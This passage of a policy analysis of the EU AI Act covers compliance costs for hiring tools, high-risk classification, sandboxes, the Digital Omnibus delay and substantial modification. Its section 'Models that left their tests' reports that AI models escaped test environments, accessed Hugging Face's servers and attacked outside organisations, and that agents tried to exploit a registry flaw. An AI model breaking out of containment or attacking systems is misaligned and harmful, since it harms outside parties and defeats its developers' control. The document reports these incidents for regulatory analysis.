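The table below applies the study's figures to three companies that sell ranking tools and assess them internally, so it includes no costs for outside audits. The second and third companies already have a quality system, an information security system and staff to run both. For the quality system, the calculation follows Renda and colleagues in treating half of most costs as fixed and the other half as growing with the number of employees. They used this formula only for firms with up to 100 employees, so the last column extends it beyond that range.

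| First-year cost | Ten employees, one tool, no quality system | Ten employees, one tool, system in place | 1,000 employees, ten tools, system in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality system | €125,000–169,000 | €5,000 | €58,000 |
| Requirements for the tools | €29,000 | €29,000 | €293,000 |
| Total | €154,000–198,000 | €34,000 | €351,000 |
| Total per tool | €154,000–198,000 | €34,000 | €35,000 |

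The start-up without a quality system would pay roughly as much to comply in its first year as to build the tool. The start-up that already has one would pay about the same per tool as the large company. On these assumptions, the cost of compliance depends much less on a firm's size than on whether it has a quality system, and the Commission left out the biggest cost a new company is likely to face, which is setting up that system.

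The actual cost could be lower, because the calculation includes €62,400 for a full-time employee to oversee the system, and a firm of ten people is unlikely to hire one. If someone spent a quarter of their time on the job instead, the total would fall to about €107,000–151,000. The Act also lets small firms run a simpler system, though nobody has published a good estimate of the savings. Legal advice would add to the cost.

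An employer that uses the tool would pay much less. The Commission estimates €5,000–8,000 a year for the staff time that human oversight takes.

### How many systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost of compliance at €100–500 million by 2025. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gave far higher figures. Mueller also warned that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system.

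CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) traces both of Mueller's figures to the Renda study, which CEPS researchers had led. Mueller seems to have reached €31 billion by applying the 17% cost to all AI investment in the EU, since 17% of the study's highest forecast for five years of investment is about €31 billion. CEPS is right that this greatly exaggerates the cost, because most AI systems are not high-risk. The €400,000 appears to be the top estimate for a new quality system plus a year's maintenance. A company of 100 that needs outside audits could pay that much, but Mueller wrote of companies that "deploy" a system, and an employer that only uses a ranking tool does not need a quality system for it.

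The total cost depends heavily on how many systems are high-risk, and nobody has counted them. Renda and colleagues assumed 10% but said the real share was unknown. The Commission assumed 5–15% before legislators had settled the list of high-risk uses. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, pointed to this uncertainty and to the missing quality system costs.

Two later studies examined whether actual products would be high-risk. ActuIA describes a survey of 113 European start-ups and seven venture capital funds, in which about a third of the start-ups expected their systems to be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies use AI, assessed 106 systems used in business. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%.

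| Source | High-risk share | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | 10% | An assumption about all AI systems |
| European Commission | 5–15% | An assumption about all AI systems |
| appliedAI | 18%, with 40% unclear | 106 systems that businesses use |
| Start-up survey | About 33% | Start-ups' expectations about their own products |
| Center for Data Innovation | 35% | Economic sectors, by value |

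The last figure is the least useful, because the Act classifies uses and not whole sectors. A university's timetable software is not high-risk merely because education is on the list. The start-up survey probably overstates the share, since founders who expect trouble from a law have more reason to answer questions about it. In the appliedAI study, the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the 40% of cases that specialists could not classify are counted. Both studies also predate the final text, which exempts systems that perform only minor tasks. A share somewhat above the Commission's range seems plausible. Unclear classification also costs start-ups money, because they have to pay a lawyer before they know whether they have any obligations.

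### What happened to investment and innovation

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) find no sign that EU regulation reduced innovation. They used a database of 4.7 million European patent applications to compare the EU with the United States and other countries, looking at the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Green Deal on climate, and the AI Act. None of these led to an absolute fall in EU patenting, and the EU outperformed the United States in AI patents. They attribute only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to stricter regulation.

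This is useful evidence against the claim that the Act caused a collapse, but it does not show that the Act helped. The high-risk rules had not started, so the study could measure only how companies reacted to the prospect of them. The EU was also subsidising research and chip production at the time, and Tomić and Dragičević argue that regulation and subsidies worked together. Patents are also a poor measure for the start-up, which might launch a good ranking tool without patenting anything, or abandon the tool without affecting patent counts.

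Data on new companies look worse for the Act. In Crunchbase, a commercial database, the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell relative to the United States in the years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. But the American boom that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would have produced much the same pattern without any European law.

Investment figures are even harder to interpret because a few huge deals dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that IT infrastructure took 65% of AI venture capital in Europe in 2025, but only 28% in the EU's 27 member states. A researcher comparing investment before and after the Act could mistake one data centre deal for an effect of the law.

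There are no good studies yet of the Act's effect on product launches. The closest evidence is a survey in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. A third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, and 60% said they had not. The main causes were data handling and safety checks, so data protection law, rather than the Act, may account for many of these changes. The survey also cannot show whether customers lost useful features or were spared harmful ones.

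### What other laws suggest

The GDPR is the best-known warning that regulation can reduce innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It estimated that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half after it took effect. The loss of new apps is more worrying because nobody can tell in advance which would have become popular.

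The comparison with the AI Act has limits. The GDPR applied to almost any app that handled Europeans' personal data, including hobby projects that earned nothing and had little reason to continue once they had to comply. The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover far fewer products, most of them sold to businesses. The GDPR also took effect across the EU on the same day, which makes it hard to separate its effect from other changes in the app store. Still, the study shows how a law can hurt small developers without reducing patent counts, because developers who abandon apps seldom file patents.

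There is also some evidence that rules help innovation. Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency start-ups covered by a new EU law with firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore, and found that the law raised venture funding by 7–9% a quarter. Almost all of the gain went to established start-ups, whose late-stage funding rose by 14–17%, while early-stage funding did not change significantly. Cryptocurrency investors had unusual reasons to welcome rules after years of fraud, so the effect on AI may be smaller. If the pattern holds, clear rules would help established companies but do little for the founders of the ranking tool.

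Rules help in this way only if companies can understand them. South Korean start-ups said the vague wording of the country's AI law could push firms towards safe but less innovative products, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026).

### Sandboxes and other help for small firms

The AI Act tries to reduce this uncertainty through regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Every member state must have at least one running by August 2027, a year later than first planned. The AI Office will run another for the whole EU and give priority to smaller companies.

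The start-up would agree a plan with the authority, develop its ranking tool under supervision and receive guidance on what the law requires. If it follows the plan in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act during the test. At the end it gets a report on what it did, which it can use as evidence in its conformity assessment. Advice from the future regulator could be more useful than a lower fine to a company that does not know what "appropriate" accuracy means.

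In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer for sandboxes, because they would invite close scrutiny, remain liable for any harm and get no tax relief or similar benefit. It is also unclear which authority is in charge when a test falls under several laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the EU's data protection bodies want national data protection authorities to be directly involved in supervising the EU-level sandbox. Their involvement would protect job applicants whose CVs a start-up uses, but would give the start-up one more regulator to satisfy.

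The best evidence on sandboxes comes from British finance. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) studied firms that entered the UK financial regulator's sandbox. After entry, these firms raised about 15% more capital than firms that had not entered, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

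The regulator chose which applicants to admit to the sandbox, so it may have picked firms that would have done well anyway. Firms entered in groups at different times, and the researchers reduced this problem by comparing early entrants with later ones. But a firm may still have applied just when it was ready to grow. Part of the benefit probably came from being chosen, because investors could see that the regulator had looked at the firm. That benefit would shrink if every start-up could get in. Financial firms also need a licence before they can trade, so early contact with the regulator saves them more than it would save a company that assesses its own hiring tool.

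A provider can also test a high-risk system outside a sandbox before it goes on sale. It must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, normally finish within six months, and obtain informed consent from the people involved. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. An employer could therefore test the ranking tool on real applicants who consented, as long as a bad score did not permanently rule them out of the job. This would give the start-up realistic data, although applicants who agree may differ from those who refuse.

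The Act's other relief for small firms, such as shorter documentation, reduces their paperwork. It does not make it cheaper to test the tool for bias, because a start-up still needs data on many applicants to do that.

### Whether the Omnibus was right

Raposo sees the Digital Omnibus as a missed opportunity because, in her view, the Act regulates too much and the EU changed the dates but kept most of its design. A provider that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in December 2027. She adds that complicated rules favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time". The Good Lobby (2026), a civil-society group, agrees that delay is no solution and that complexity shuts out small firms, but it also worries that people affected by AI systems will be unable to challenge them.

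Other critics think the Omnibus gave away too much. Verdict, a trade publication, warned that the delay risked putting speed to market above people's rights. A woman rejected by a biased tool in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original Act promised from August 2026. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, adds that postponing the rules would weaken the EU's influence on standards elsewhere.

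The Commission's own figures leave the cost of the rules unclear. Its Omnibus proposal projected savings of €297–433 million, nearly as much as the top estimate made in 2021 for the entire cost of compliance. Either the 2021 estimate was too low or the two figures count different things, since the savings include those of public authorities. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment of the Omnibus because it considered the changes technical. The proposal would also have weakened protection more than the final law did, by ending registration for systems that providers consider exempt and relieving companies of the AI literacy duty entirely.

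The delay is easier to defend than either side acknowledges. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that companies can comply without harmonised standards, but that nobody can enforce the rules until member states have set up their authorities, and many had not. New York's experience suggests that applicants gain little from a law that officials barely enforce. The lasting exemption for older systems is much harder to justify, because it will continue after the authorities are ready.

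Raposo's argument that the EU overregulates is weaker than her argument against the delay. Most of her examples concern rules that are unclear, duplicated or unfinished, and the EU could fix those without requiring less of companies. A finished standard on bias, with a test the ten-person start-up can afford to run, would probably help it more than another year's delay.

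## Whether rules and approvals can keep up with changing systems

Providers may replace the models inside their hiring tools several times before the EU's standards committee finishes its test for bias. Critics of detailed rules conclude that any requirement fixed in advance becomes outdated. Supporters of private verifiers want testers to be able to change their methods without waiting for a new law, and Japan avoids rigid early rules for a similar reason.

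Defenders of the AI Act argue that its requirements are general enough to last. A ranking tool must have "appropriate" accuracy whatever technique it uses, and the provider must keep monitoring it after sale. On this view, only the technical details go out of date, and experts can replace those without amending the law.

General wording may keep a law current, but a conformity assessment describes a tool only as it was when assessed. The Act therefore needs a way to determine when a tool has changed so much that its assessment no longer applies.

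### When a change creates a new system

Under Article 3(23), a change made after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment.

Legislators took the idea from product law. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that, under the Commission's guide to product rules, manufacturers who change a product need not repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. The guide also treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

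A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning changes in advance and describing them in the technical documentation. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) compares this with American rules for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then retrain its model without a new application if it follows the plan and meets the criteria in it. The FDA reads the plan before authorising it, whereas the provider of a hiring tool, under internal control, both writes and approves its own plan.

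### Replacing the model inside the ranking tool

Suppose a start-up builds its ranking tool on another company's language model. The start-up states in its documentation that it will retrain the tool every month on recent applications. A year later it switches to a newer language model, and accuracy on its test set rises from 82% to 87%.

A new assessment is probably due. The start-up planned for retraining but not for a different model, and the model affects how the tool reads every CV. The start-up could argue that a more accurate tool still complies, since Article 3(23) covers only changes that actually affect compliance. But Recital 128 refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. In any case, the start-up cannot know that the tool still complies until it repeats its accuracy and bias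 tests, which would be much of the work of a new assessment.

Better planning would change the answer. In the table, the women's ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's.

| What the first assessment planned | Results with the new model | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining only | Accuracy 87%, women's ratio 0.93 | Probably |
| A new model, if accuracy is at least 80% and the women's ratio at least 0.90 | Accuracy 87%, women's ratio 0.93 | No |
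| The same plan | Accuracy 87%, women's ratio 0.84 | Yes, if the start-up releases this version |

These answers are inferences from the law's wording. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to EOC's copy of the Commission text *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In the last case, the start-up would do better to follow the FDA's advice to manufacturers, which is to record a change that fails its criteria but not implement it.

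Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. But a start-up should not be able to avoid ever reassessing its tool by planning for "any newer model", because planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, and that plan sets no limits. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions that would reveal this flaw, such as how the provider distinguishes relevant changes from minor ones.

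Employers change tools too. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. This is likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. It is less clear whether the same would apply if the retailer only lowered the cut-off for its shortlist in the vendor's own settings.

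A deployer can also avoid the rule by choosing how it changes a model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a deployer might steer the model with prompts instead of retraining it, then argue that the change was too small to count, even if the effect is the same. An academic proposal by Hacker and Holweg, reported in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), would make this easier because it would class system prompts as insubstantial changes and major retraining as substantial. A rule based on how the tool treats applicants would be harder to avoid.

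### Monitoring and gradual change

If each monthly update lowers the women's ratio by 0.01, it will fall from 0.93 to 0.81 in a year, although no single update looks important. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check of whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. The check would add little work for a provider that already monitors its tool properly. Schnurr also wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. This exemption would suit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that published his paper.

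Monitoring after sale should reveal a decline like this, and the provider must also report serious incidents. The Act's definition of these includes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns.

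Such a system works best for harm that somebody notices. A hospital will usually know that a patient died, but the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants will only learn that the tool disadvantages women if employers send back results broken down by sex.

### What makes it the same system

Ferrario treats substantial modification as a version of the old philosophical question of when a changed object stops being the same object. On his account, an AI system stays the same over time if it keeps its function and commitments and meets those commitments to the same degree.

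Ferrario imagines a hospital tool that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it nightly for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its results. Its accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. The tool's commitments are now different, so his criteria support the clinicians unless the provider had planned the changes.

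The example shows the risk of judging a tool by accuracy alone. But Ferrario's own measure has a related weakness, because it combines all the commitments into one overall level. A gain in accuracy could hide a loss for women, so separate limits, like those in the table above, are safer.

He also finds that the Act has no test for whether two copies of a stand-alone system count as the same system. If an authority finds bias in the ranking tool at one employer, it must decide whether the finding also applies at another employer that uses different settings.

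Even a permitted update can mislead the people who use a tool. A recruiter may have learned that a score above 80 usually means a strong candidate. After an update, the same CV scores 72, and she doesn't know why. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, call this "update opacity". They propose that providers set thresholds in advance and tell users only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system, since users would soon stop reading the notices if every change were announced.

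### Agents without a fixed purpose

An AI agent plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejection emails. The Act does not mention agents, but its definition of an AI system covers them, and a recruitment agent is high-risk because it is used for hiring. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk class to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

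After an AI system is classified, its provider has to document what it does before selling it, but an agent chooses some of its actions while it runs. An agent told to fill a vacancy might read only CVs one day and search candidates' social media the next. It would then be doing something nobody had assessed, even though its software hadn't changed.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. They advise providers to list every external action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also advise providers to limit the agent's permissions with controls outside the model, so that an agent without web access, for example, cannot search social media even if it plans to.

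This advice suits an agent built for recruitment, but a general office assistant has no conformity assessment to compare its behaviour with. An HR employee might ask it to summarise CVs and then to compare the candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear when such use makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The relevant rule is written as if somebody decided to change the assistant's purpose, but an agent might start comparing candidates by itself as part of a larger task. If the threshold for becoming a provider is low, many ordinary employers will cross it without realising, but if it is high, an assistant could rank applicants without anyone having tested it for that.

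Connected systems cause a similar problem. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's risk-scoring tool receives a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A second tool uses those scores to decide when to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. The second tool may now perform less well, although nobody has changed it.

### Models that left their tests

Approval before sale comes too late if a model does harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing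 and attacked three organisations.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, days after the OpenAI incident became public. It first used them that month to ask leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office had judged the documents the companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. The questions cover security, outside evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

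Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. On 6 December the Commission was still saying publicly that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", but a model breaking out of a test environment probably doesn't count as that. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

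People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks that may come from development as well as from sale and use. The Commission also counts loss of control and offensive hacking among the risks the rules cover, according to Fortune (2026).

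The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better. Exempting research makes sense when an experiment affects nobody outside the company, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in one. But Article 2(8) contains no exception for accidents, so a court could side with the companies. Their case would be weaker for any model already on the market when they tested it.

The answer also affects ordinary testing. Schnurr notes that developers often try out new models on public comparison sites or with selected customers before release. Providers of high-risk systems can test them in real conditions under supervision, but there seems to be no equivalent for general-purpose models. A strict reading of the exemption could burden many harmless trials, while a loose one could let developers call almost any early release a test.

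Incident reporting has been patchy. OpenAI told the AI Office about an incident involving Hugging Face but filed no formal report on a separate one involving RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident and said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

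The law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A narrow definition of a serious incident defeats the purpose of an early warning, since a failed break-in can reveal the same fault as a successful one. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have little legal reason not to report.

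### How each approach updates its rules

| Approach | How the details change | What it gives up in certainty |
|---|---|---|
| EU standards | Committees revise them and the Commission cites the new version | Little once a standard exists; until then, providers must defend their own methods |
| EU codes of practice | Experts redraft them without a new law | Following a code gives no presumption of conformity |
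| Published safety frameworks (California, New York) | Developers review their own frameworks every year | The public cannot know which limits will apply next year |
| Independent audits and verification (Illinois, California) | Auditors improve their methods as they learn | Two audits may not be comparable |
| State testing (China) | Officials revise the standard and can ask for more than it requires | A company cannot be sure that the published pass mark is enough |
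| Guidance (Japan, UK) | Ministries and regulators rewrite it | Following it does not guarantee that a court will agree |

Amending the law can be faster than developing a standard. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the first AI standard took more than three years from the Commission's request to its citation.

How quickly rules need to change depends on the risk. A comparison of how often a tool shortlists men and women will mean much the same in 2032 as in 2027, whatever model the tool uses, because it measures the result rather than the technique. A fixed test therefore sacrifices little flexibility and gives the start-up a definite target. With frontier models, the dangers change. A test written for chatbots that only answer questions would not have checked whether an agent could leave its test environment. For these models, it is worth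 accepting some loss of certainty to have codes and auditing methods that experts can revise quickly.
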